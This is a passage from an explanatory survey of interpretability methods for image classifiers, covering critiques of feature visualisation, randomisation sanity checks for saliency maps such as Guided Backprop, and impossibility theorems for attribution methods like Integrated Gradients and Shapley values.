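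This objection probably explains a reduced score better than it explains a score near 0. Photographs of cats have different backgrounds too, so S already allows for much of this variation. An image that kept only the features the network uses to identify cats should still resemble photographs of cats more than a photograph of a pizza does.

The scores are also less certain in layers where S and D are close, because a small error in either changes the score a lot. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve for the rest.

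They concluded that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images." This conclusion is broad for a test of one network, one way of making the images and ten classes, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The test also did not cover units inside the network, and most of the preferred images in the previous section were for such units.

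The test is also purely correlational. An intervention would show more directly whether the routes differ. Researchers could find the units in a middle layer that a class's preferred image activates most, ablate them while the network processes photographs of that class, and measure how far the class's logit falls. They could then repeat the measurement after ablating the same number of units that the photographs activate most. If the first ablation hardly lowers the logit and the second lowers it a lot, the preferred image relies on units that matter little for photographs.

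### Why a high score would not be enough

Geirhos and colleagues present passing their test as necessary, but not sufficient, for trusting a preferred image. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A preferred image showing a realistic cow on grass would score high, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass the test automatically and can mislead in the same way.

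*Feature Accentuation* applied a version of the test to its own images. Ordinary preferred images again scored poorly. The accentuated images resembled photographs of their class even more than those photographs resembled each other, so the paper calls them "supernatural". They have an advantage, though, because the search begins with a photograph and stays close to it. The paper also warns that realistic images don't guarantee good explanations, and that revealing an irrelevant feature the network relies on may require an image that departs from the photograph.

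Accentuated images didn't help people much either. When participants chose which of two images would strongly activate a unit, they were right 58% of the time with accentuated images, 56% with photographs that strongly activate the unit, and 50% with no explanation.

Görgün and colleagues gave preferred images for ImageNet classes back to ResNet-50, the network used to generate them. It assigned only 21% of the images made by the 2017 method to the intended class, and 29% of those made by MACO. This can happen because an image optimised to maximise one class's logit can raise another class's even higher. The images for five dog breeds also caused nearly identical activations in the layer before the output, unlike those for any real photograph.

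ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the right class, and their activations fell among those for photographs of the right breed. But VITAL optimises its images to match the activations that photographs cause, so a high score on the similarity test would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that doesn't.

### Predicting a unit from its extremes

A theorem in *Don't trust your eyes* shows that even a better search could not solve these problems for the ambitious goal of using a unit's extremes to predict its activation on any other input.

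The theorem treats the unit as a function f. Its input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, and its output is also between 0 and 1. The observer gets more than activation maximisation can deliver in practice: an input where f is truly at its highest, one where it is truly at its lowest, and the activation at each. The observer may then use any rule at all to turn these four facts into predictions. Geirhos and colleagues consider three standards for success:

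- predicting the exact activation on any new input
- predicting it to within a chosen margin of error
- predicting only whether it is closer to the unit's highest or lowest activation.

The units f(x) = x and f′(x) = ReLU(100x − 99) each have a single input. Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so an observer could receive the same four facts about each. At x = 0.9, f outputs 0.9, while f′ outputs ReLU(90 − 99) = ReLU(−9) = 0. Any rule that predicts the output from those facts must make the same prediction for both units, so it will be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. It can't even meet the third standard, because f's output is closer to the maximum and f′'s is closer to the minimum.

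The function f′ is 0 for every x up to 0.99, so x = 0 is only one of many lowest points, but giving the flat part a very slight slope would make the lowest point unique and barely change the result.

An observer who always predicts the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that, for many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any rule and any function of such a kind, there is another function of the same kind, with the same extremes, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

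The proof uses a pair of functions much like the pair above. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs and then climbs, while the other reaches its maximum by the halfway point. There they differ by the full range, so any single prediction must be off by at least half the range for one of them.

| What the observer knows about the unit in advance | Exact activation | Within a margin | Closer to highest or lowest |
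|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic, convex or made up of straight pieces | No | No | No |
| Its activation can't change faster than a known rate | No | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

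For convex functions, whose graphs never curve downwards, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half. A straight-line function of one input is predictable because two points determine the line.

The result for weighted sums is perhaps the most surprising, since these functions are so simple. Let s again stand for stripes and r for roundness, and suppose one unit computes 0.9s + 0.1(1 − r) and another computes 0.1s + 0.9(1 − r). Both reach their maximum of 1 on something fully striped with no roundness, and their minimum of 0 on a plain ball. On a striped ball, the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. The preferred input is striped and not round for both units, so it doesn't show which property affects the output more.

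### The limits of the theorem

The theorem is about what an observer can guarantee in the worst case. It doesn't show how often training produces units like f′. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. The guarantee would also have to hold for every possible input, including static, whereas researchers mostly want to predict responses to photographs.

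Real units seem easier to predict than the worst case. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did much better than chance with preferred images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows a rule to work well on particular units. The task was also easier, because the experiments used only photographs with extreme activations. Geirhos and colleagues add that an observer currently cannot know in advance whether the guess will work for a given unit.

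They also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units, they started the search from photographs that already activated the unit strongly and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. People had scored higher on units whose first few steps were straighter (the rank correlation between angle and score was −0.36), but the straightness of the whole path was essentially uncorrelated with their scores (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

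The theorem also assumes that the observer sees only the extremes. Researchers usually look at photographs from the dataset too, which is how the spoon was found. Geirhos and colleagues argue that adding a unit's top five or ten photographs would not restore the guarantee, because two functions can share all those peaks and still differ close to them. Photographs from the whole range of activations should help more. In the example above, a single measurement at x = 0.9 is enough to distinguish f from f′.

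Viewers of dataset photographs still have to work out which part of each picture mattered. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied learned features in a vision transformer, a network that combines information from across the image. The patch where a feature was most active often hadn't caused the activation. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose. Han and colleagues used attribution methods to find the relevant patches, then checked them by inserting patches and measuring the feature's activation again.

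Two papers illustrate how far a unit's maximum can be from its ordinary behaviour. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised a stimulus for a region associated with faces in a model that predicts brain activity. The predicted response was about four times that for a photograph of a face. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the model treats the stimulus as a face in any everyday sense. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied activation maximisation to a diffusion model, which generates pictures in a series of steps. One learned feature gave its strongest preferred image at a different step from the one where it was most often active.

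### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend preferred images for exploratory work, in which researchers look for hypotheses, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They also advise researchers to combine preferred images with other methods, including dataset photographs, and to run the similarity test on any new way of making the images.

Someone with access to a network can change its preferred images almost arbitrarily while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise regulators and other auditors not to rely on preferred images when inspecting a model that someone else trained.

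*Probing the Probes* (2025) contains a good example of exploratory use. It compares two ways of finding a direction in a network's activations that represents a concept, such as "boat". One method learns from whole images, and the other also uses the object's location in each image. When the researchers made images to match each direction, those from the first method showed more of the object's usual background, such as water around boats and grass around horses. This suggests the first method partly picks up the background.

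The synthetic images can't confirm this suggestion, since the search might add water for other reasons. But anyone could test it with photographs of boats on land and of open water without boats. If the first method's direction responds much more strongly to the water without boats than the second method's direction, the background explanation is probably right.

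## Heat maps that hardly change when the network's weights are randomised

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray and applied Guided Backprop, a popular method for drawing heat maps, to one of the X-rays. They then replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and drew the map again. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable.

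The second network's estimates are worthless, so a map that fits both networks equally well can't show what the first one learned about bones and age. A doctor who saw only the first map could not tell.

A heat map may explain more directly than a preferred image why a unit fired on a given photograph, depending on how the method computes the map. A heat map starts from the input that excited the unit, whereas a preferred image shows what could excite it.

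### How the maps are computed

The simplest way to make a heat map, described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), is to take the gradient of a class's logit with respect to every pixel and display its size as brightness. Activation maximisation uses the same kind of gradient, but to change the image rather than to make a heat map.

To compute the gradient, a program works backwards from the logit through the layers. If a unit's total was negative when the network processed the image, the ReLU turned it into zero and would still do so if the total changed slightly, so the correct gradient to pass back is zero. If the total was positive, the program passes the gradient back through the ReLU unchanged.

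These maps are usually noisy, and two other methods change the rule to get cleaner ones. The deconvolution method from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) blocks every negative gradient at a ReLU, whether or not the total input was positive. Guided Backprop, published the following year, blocks a gradient if either the gradient or the total input is negative. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), negative gradients are discarded because they decrease the activation the researcher wants to visualise.

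The table applies the three rules to a single ReLU, using the definitions in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018).

| Unit's total before ReLU | Gradient arriving from above | Plain gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided Backprop passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
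| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After either change, the numbers that reach the pixels are in general no longer the gradient of the logit.

SmoothGrad deals with noise in heat maps by adding random noise to the image many times, computing a map for each noisy copy and averaging the maps. For the toy network's faintly striped ball, s is 0.5, the value at which unit g begins to respond. About half of the noisy copies fall above that value, where g's gradient for stripes is 2, and half fall below it, where the gradient is 0. SmoothGrad therefore gives g an average gradient of about 1.

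Grad-CAM gives each channel in a convolutional layer, usually the last one, a weight equal to the logit's gradient averaged over all positions in that channel. It then multiplies each channel's grid of activations by its weight, adds up the grids and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the map shows 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6 and the map shows 0. The map is coarse, so researchers sometimes multiply it by a Guided Backprop map to recover fine detail, a combination called Guided Grad-CAM.

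All these methods can explain either a hidden unit or a class, because the backward calculation can start from any activation. The deconvolution method was designed to show what excites individual channels at any layer, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes its results in terms of "units of interest". Grad-CAM has to use grids from a layer below the unit.

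### Sensitivity and contribution

On input A, the gradient of unit h is 2 with respect to stripes and 1 with respect to roundness. A gradient map therefore scores roundness half as high as stripes, even though nothing in A is round. The map shows how sensitive h is to roundness rather than how much roundness contributed to h's activation.

A method called Gradient × Input fixes this case by multiplying each gradient by the input's value, which leaves roundness with no credit.

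A heat map can also miss a feature that the unit depends on. If a unit's activation rises with the amount of striping, s, until s = 0.5 and then stays at 1, its gradient on a fully striped input is zero. Both the plain gradient and Gradient × Input therefore assign the stripes a score of zero, although the activation would be 0 without them. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, was designed partly to handle this problem.

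Adebayo and colleagues illustrate their argument with a weighted sum of two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the gradient map changes whenever the weights do, as they think a good map should. The map fully describes the function's general behaviour, but it is the same for every input, so it can't distinguish a case where x₁ raised the output from one where x₁ was zero. A method can therefore depend entirely on what a network has learned and still fail to explain a particular firing.

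### Two randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned in two ways.

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random values. One version started at the output layer and worked down, randomising another layer at each step until no learned weights were left. The other randomised a single layer at a time and left the rest intact. The test covered Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which was randomised in 17 stages. It also covered small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

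They compared the maps before and after in four ways:

- rank correlation of the pixel scores, including their signs
- rank correlation after dropping the signs
- SSIM, an index that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches
- correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

As a check, they compared real gradient maps with pure noise and got values within 0.005 of zero on all four measures.

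Changing one weight in the toy network is a small version of the test. The "tiger" logit is h + g. On input A its gradient is 4 for stripes and 1 for roundness, and Guided Backprop gives the same result. If we flip the sign of g's weight, the logit becomes h − g, which is highest for striped balls. On A, a small change in stripes now changes h and g by the same amount, so the logit stays the same and the plain gradient is 0 for stripes and 1 for roundness. Guided Backprop blocks the negative gradient at g and gives 2 for stripes and 1 for roundness. Stripes still rank first, so the rank correlation between its maps before and after the flip would be 1.

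In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the small networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps resemble those from a network trained on the real labels, the maps reveal little about how images relate to those labels.

| Method | Randomised weights | Shuffled labels |
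|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate pieces |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Judged a failure overall |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

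For the methods in the last row, the result depends heavily on how the maps are compared. A bird's outline was still visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the correlation with the original maps stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline remains because these methods multiply the gradient by the image, so even a random gradient gives a picture with the image's structure. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that the test should use signed scores and that their method passes it.

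Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but not on every measure. On SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backprop's did. Its coarse, smooth maps may score as similar only because SSIM compares small patches.

### Why Guided Backprop draws edges

A classical edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several heat maps and found that Guided Backprop's were among the most similar. The edges often fell on the object that the network had named, so a viewer could easily mistake them for an explanation.

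Nie and colleagues worked out why this happens. They started with a network that has random weights, one layer of small filters, a ReLU and an output layer. Each filter multiplies the pixels in a small patch by its weights and adds up the results.

Suppose a patch has only two pixels, (1, 0), and four filters have weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The last two filters give negative totals, so the ReLU turns them off. The two active filters add up to (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. The plain gradient usually doesn't reproduce the patch, because the output layer gives some filters positive weights and others negative ones. With output weights of 1 and −1, the two active filters combine to (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch.

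Guided Backprop removes the filters with negative output weights. In a layer with many random filters, the remaining ones still point towards the patch on average, so their sum is roughly a copy of it. This happens at every position, so the copies together rebuild the image. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters the map approximates the input image for every class. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, they estimate that about a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. Small patches are important, because a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse copy than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

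Training changes which parts of the image are copied into the heat map. Filters in the first layer learn to respond to edges, so smooth patches activate few of them and disappear from the map. Later layers remove more patches, leaving a partial copy of the image in which edges are prominent.

The explanation for trained networks is less rigorous than the proof for random ones. It relies on the observation that different units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, have similarly distributed weights. Nie and colleagues infer that Guided Backprop produces nearly the same map for any two of these units. If so, the map for one unit gives almost no information about why that unit fired and another did not. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work by Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi that also found that some of these methods distinguish poorly between neurons.

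Nie and colleagues' experiments support the inference for classes. They picked two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the maps for the two logits. The plain gradient's maps differed much more than those of Guided Backprop or deconvolution. In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda almost imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backprop map barely changed.

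Guided Backprop does depend somewhat on the weights. For VGG-16 with random weights, it reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a cat, but for the trained network it left out much of the background. Randomising only the trained network's fully connected layers made almost no difference, so the loss of background came from training the convolutional layers. Adebayo and colleagues' statement that some methods are "independent" of the model is therefore too strong as a general description of Guided Backprop. Their X-ray example shows only that the method's dependence on the weights can be too weak to see.

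### When a random network highlights the right thing

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that the maps for a trained network and a randomised one can be similar because both are correct. An MNIST picture contains a digit on an empty background. A trained network relies on the digit, and a random network has nothing else to respond to. The similarity then comes from the pictures, not the method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

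They describe the task as a confounder, which is something that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researcher tests it on. They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
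- They added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify what had been added.
- They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of five classes.

Guided Backprop's maps differed visibly between trained and random networks on all three tasks. On the second task, the maps highlighted the digit for one network and the added shape for the other. On the third task, they highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

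These results refute the claim that Guided Backprop always ignores the weights. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes, failing the test on one task doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights in general. But the evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, and it only compares different networks. A network that never has to name the baboon may learn filters that ignore it, so the baboon would vanish even if Guided Backprop only made a partial copy of the image. A more informative test would be to train one network to name both objects and draw maps for its "espresso" and "baboon" logits. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that Guided Backprop would highlight both objects in both maps.

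Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies to the X-ray, where bones probably account for most of the visible structure. The objection could be tested by pasting a small symbol into the corner of some X-rays and training a second network to detect the symbol. If Guided Backprop still outlined the bones for that network, the choice of task could no longer explain the outlines.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) found that results also depend on the network. The paper tested Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients and their SmoothGrad versions on three networks that locate objects in pictures. It scored each method on how the maps for 15 detections changed when the weights were randomised, with higher scores for greater sensitivity. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions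 of Guided Backprop scored 1 and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

They concluded that explainability depends more on the model than on the method. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backprop's special rule never applies and, as they note, the method reduces to the plain gradient. Its high score on that model is therefore not evidence in favour of Guided Backprop.

### Faults in the test itself

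Guided Backprop does badly when researchers randomise the network, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that it did well when they damaged the image. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that a map scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. The regions that Guided Backprop scored highest mattered substantially more than those from the plain gradient, Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients. So did those from several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which divides a logit's value among the units below it, layer by layer.

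Guided Backprop may do well on the blurring test because it tends to highlight detailed regions. Blurring fur removes more information than blurring a clear sky, whatever the network has learned. Running the same test on an ordinary edge detector would show how much of Guided Backprop's success requires a network.

Binder and colleagues also found two faults in the randomisation test. The first is that the test gives noise an excellent score. SSIM contains a factor that measures how two patches vary together, and this factor is close to zero for unrelated noise. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots each time would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain the plain gradient's good result.

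The second fault is that randomising the weights from the top layer down leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the random layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues observed this in VGG-16 when they kept the weights up to layer 12 and randomised the rest.

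Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the weights are randomised. If two groups contain the same number of activations, and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to the next unit under random weights, according to Binder and colleagues' formula.

ResNets change even less, because their skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the result. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with their original values, so a heat map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

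They accept the basic idea that a change in the network's behaviour should change the map. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, and not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it limits how far their objections can defend Guided Backprop in the X-ray case. The network there had random weights in every layer, so it had no trained lower layers that could explain the similarity. The objection about noise is more a reason to distrust a pass than a failure.

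### Repairs and current practice

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, which they developed further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for Model Parameter Randomisation Test) uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and doesn't measure similarity at all. It asks how much more complex the map becomes:

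score = (complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

If the complexity rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. The score avoids the problems with SSIM and with randomising from the top, but it assumes that a trained network should produce the simpler map. Guided Backprop might well satisfy that assumption for an unimportant reason. Nie and colleagues found that it copies every detail of the picture when VGG-16 has random weights but drops some of the background when the network is trained, so randomising the weights would probably raise the measured complexity.

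Researchers were still using the original test in 2025. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it as a measure of fidelity (whether an explanation reflects the model) and describes it as applicable to other kinds of explanation if their similarity can be measured. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used it to check a new method. After one layer's weights were shuffled, the new maps' rank correlations with the original map ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the order of shuffling, which is enough for a yes-or-no check. *REPEAT* (2024) used the Efficient version because the original can take a lot of computation, and applied it to estimates of a map's uncertainty instead of the map itself.

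*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, combined Efficient MPRT with a test called Random Logit. Random Logit leaves the network unchanged and compares the map for one class with the map for another. This is a more direct check than randomising weights for the weakness that Nie and colleagues found in Guided Backprop. However, the study measured similarity with SSIM, so noisy maps may again get good scores.

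The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still credits Guided Backprop with better interpretability because its maps are sharper. But according to Nie and colleagues, that sharpness comes from copying the image.

Other researchers have tried to build networks that need no separate method for drawing heat maps. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) modified a vision transformer to process each image patch separately and add the results to get each logit. The heat map displays the terms of that sum, so it shows how much each patch contributed to the logit rather than how sensitive the logit is to that patch. They evaluated the maps by adding and removing parts of the image, and report that the design reduces accuracy somewhat.

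Even these exact contributions do not show how the logit would change if a patch were removed. The network gives each patch a weight that depends on the other patches, and the weights must add up to one. Removing a patch changes the other patches' weights, so the logit may change by more or less than the contribution the map assigned to the removed patch.

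## Equal attributions, different behaviour

The modified vision transformer computes each logit as a sum with one term per patch, so a patch's share of the logit is its term. Most networks have no such sum. On the faintly striped ball, unit h reaches 1 only because stripes and roundness together exceed its threshold, and the formula ReLU(2s + r − 1) doesn't determine how much of that 1 is due to each.

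Some attribution methods guarantee that their scores add up exactly to the change in a unit's activation between a baseline and the input. This corrects a fault of gradient maps. People also use the scores to predict how the network would respond if the input changed, but the guarantee doesn't cover those predictions.

### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated Gradients is the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It starts at a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, collecting gradients on the way. The score of input number i is

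IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the quantity to explain, such as a logit or a hidden unit's activation. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average gradient along the line between them. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations give a good approximation.

Integrated gradients solves this problem for the unit whose activation stops rising at s = 0.5, where a gradient map gives the stripes of a fully striped input a score of 0. With a stripeless baseline, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 1, by the change in s, also 1, gives the stripes a score of 1.

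Integrated Gradients has two properties that matter for the rest of this section:

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change from the baseline to the input.
- Linearity: if one function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The "tiger" logit is h + g, so by linearity the score of stripes for the logit is their score for h plus their score for g. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets people read each score as a portion of the change in output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions."

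### Averaging over orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to a unit, we start from the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the activation changes each time. An input's Shapley value is the average change in activation when it is switched, taken over all possible orders. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes this as the input's expected contribution when the order is random.

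The baseline for the faintly striped ball has no stripes and no roundness. Switching on either property alone leaves h at 0, and then switching on the other raises it to 1. Whichever property is switched on second accounts for the whole increase, so averaging over the two orders gives each property 0.5. Integrated Gradients also gives each property 0.5.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a group of methods based on Shapley values. The paper proves that only these values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

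Sundararajan and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem for methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Only the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. But they acknowledge that Shapley values, which average over many paths, meet the same conditions, and the two methods can disagree. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) outputs the smaller of its inputs. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole change of 1, because x₁ is smaller all along the line. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

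Both answers reflect something true about the function. Setting either input to 0 would bring the output to 0, so both are necessary. But a slight change in x₁ would affect the output, while a slight change in x₂ would not. A reader needs to know the method to tell which of these facts the scores reflect.

The choice of method often depends on how much computation it takes. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so researchers have to sample a few orders or treat regions as single inputs.

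### The baseline is part of the question

On input A, which has full stripes and nothing round, h is 1. The table gives the scores from both methods for three baselines.

| Baseline | h at baseline | Change in h | Integrated Gradients: stripes, roundness | Shapley: stripes, roundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stripes, not round (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Plain ball (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
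| Striped ball (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

With baseline (0, 0), roundness never changes, so the whole attribution goes to stripes. With the plain ball as the baseline, stripes increase and roundness decreases along the line to A. The sum inside the ReLU is 2α + (1 − α) − 1 = α, so h is active all along the line and its gradients stay at 2 for stripes and 1 for roundness. Stripes rise by 1 and get an attribution of 2 × 1 = 2, while roundness falls by 1 and gets 1 × (−1) = −1.

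Both rows are correct, and both add up to the same change of 1. The first explains why h is 1 rather than its value for something plain and flat. The second explains why h is 1 rather than its value for a plain ball, and the loss of roundness counts against that change. In the last row, the stripes get an attribution of 0 because the striped ball has them too, even though h would be 0 without them.

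Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the scores seem to divide the output itself. This advice rules out the striped ball but allows the other two baselines, including the plain ball, because h is 0 at both.

A black image usually meets this requirement for image classifiers. But the formula multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, which is zero for a black pixel. In a photograph of a tiger, the fully black parts of the stripes would therefore get a score of zero, however much the classifier depends on them. With a white baseline, those parts could get nonzero scores, but anything fully white would get zero.

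The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) identifies other choices that affect the scores besides the baseline: the path, what counts as a feature being absent, which altered inputs a method tries, and the rule for passing credit back through the layers. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Reporting the baseline makes clear which question the scores address, but the reader may want the answer to a different one.

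### Two functions with one attribution

Consider two functions of a single input:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.75)

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 1. Because x is the only input, any complete method must give it a score of 1 in both cases. Yet if x increases slightly from 1, f₁ rises and f₂ falls.

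Suppose the function scores loan applications and x measures how much an applicant has already borrowed and repaid. An applicant who learns that x contributed +1 to the score might borrow more to improve it. This would raise the score under f₁ but lower it under f₂.

Integrated Gradients computes the gradients that would have warned the applicant, but it then averages them. On the line from 0 to 1, the gradient of f₂ is 2 for the first three quarters and −2 for the last quarter. The average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1, which does not show that f₂ rises and then falls.

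Similarly, a score of zero does not show that the model ignored an input. If we move the bend in f₂ from 0.75 to 0.5, the function rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Every complete method then gives x a score of 0, although the output depends on x throughout.

### What "random guessing" means

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of example into a general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They treat using an attribution as a test between two hypotheses about a model, such as "the output rises when this feature increases slightly" and "it does not". A person sees the attribution scores and may use any rule, including a randomised one, to choose between the hypotheses.

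Sensitivity and specificity measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability that it returns "rises" when that is true, and specificity is the probability that it returns "does not rise" when that is true. For each measure, Bilodeau and colleagues use the model on which the rule does worst.

Suppose a rule answers "rises" with probability p whenever the score is 1. It is right about f₁ with probability p and about f₂ with probability 1 − p. Its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so they add up to at most 1. Ignoring the attribution and answering "rises" with probability p every time would do just as well, so in this sense an attribution may be no better than random guessing.

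The theorem limits specificity to at most 1 − sensitivity for every complete and linear attribution method, provided that the class of possible models is moderately rich. Roughly, a model must be able to behave in any way near the input and still bend elsewhere to make up the difference. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition, but linear models don't because they can't bend. If the model must be linear, f₂ is impossible, so a score of 1 for a change of 1 in x determines the slope everywhere.

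Completeness fixes the score when a function has only one input. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up several such functions, each of a different input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give no credit to an input that a function ignores, so each input's score depends only on its own function. One can therefore choose the scores independently of the model's behaviour near the input.
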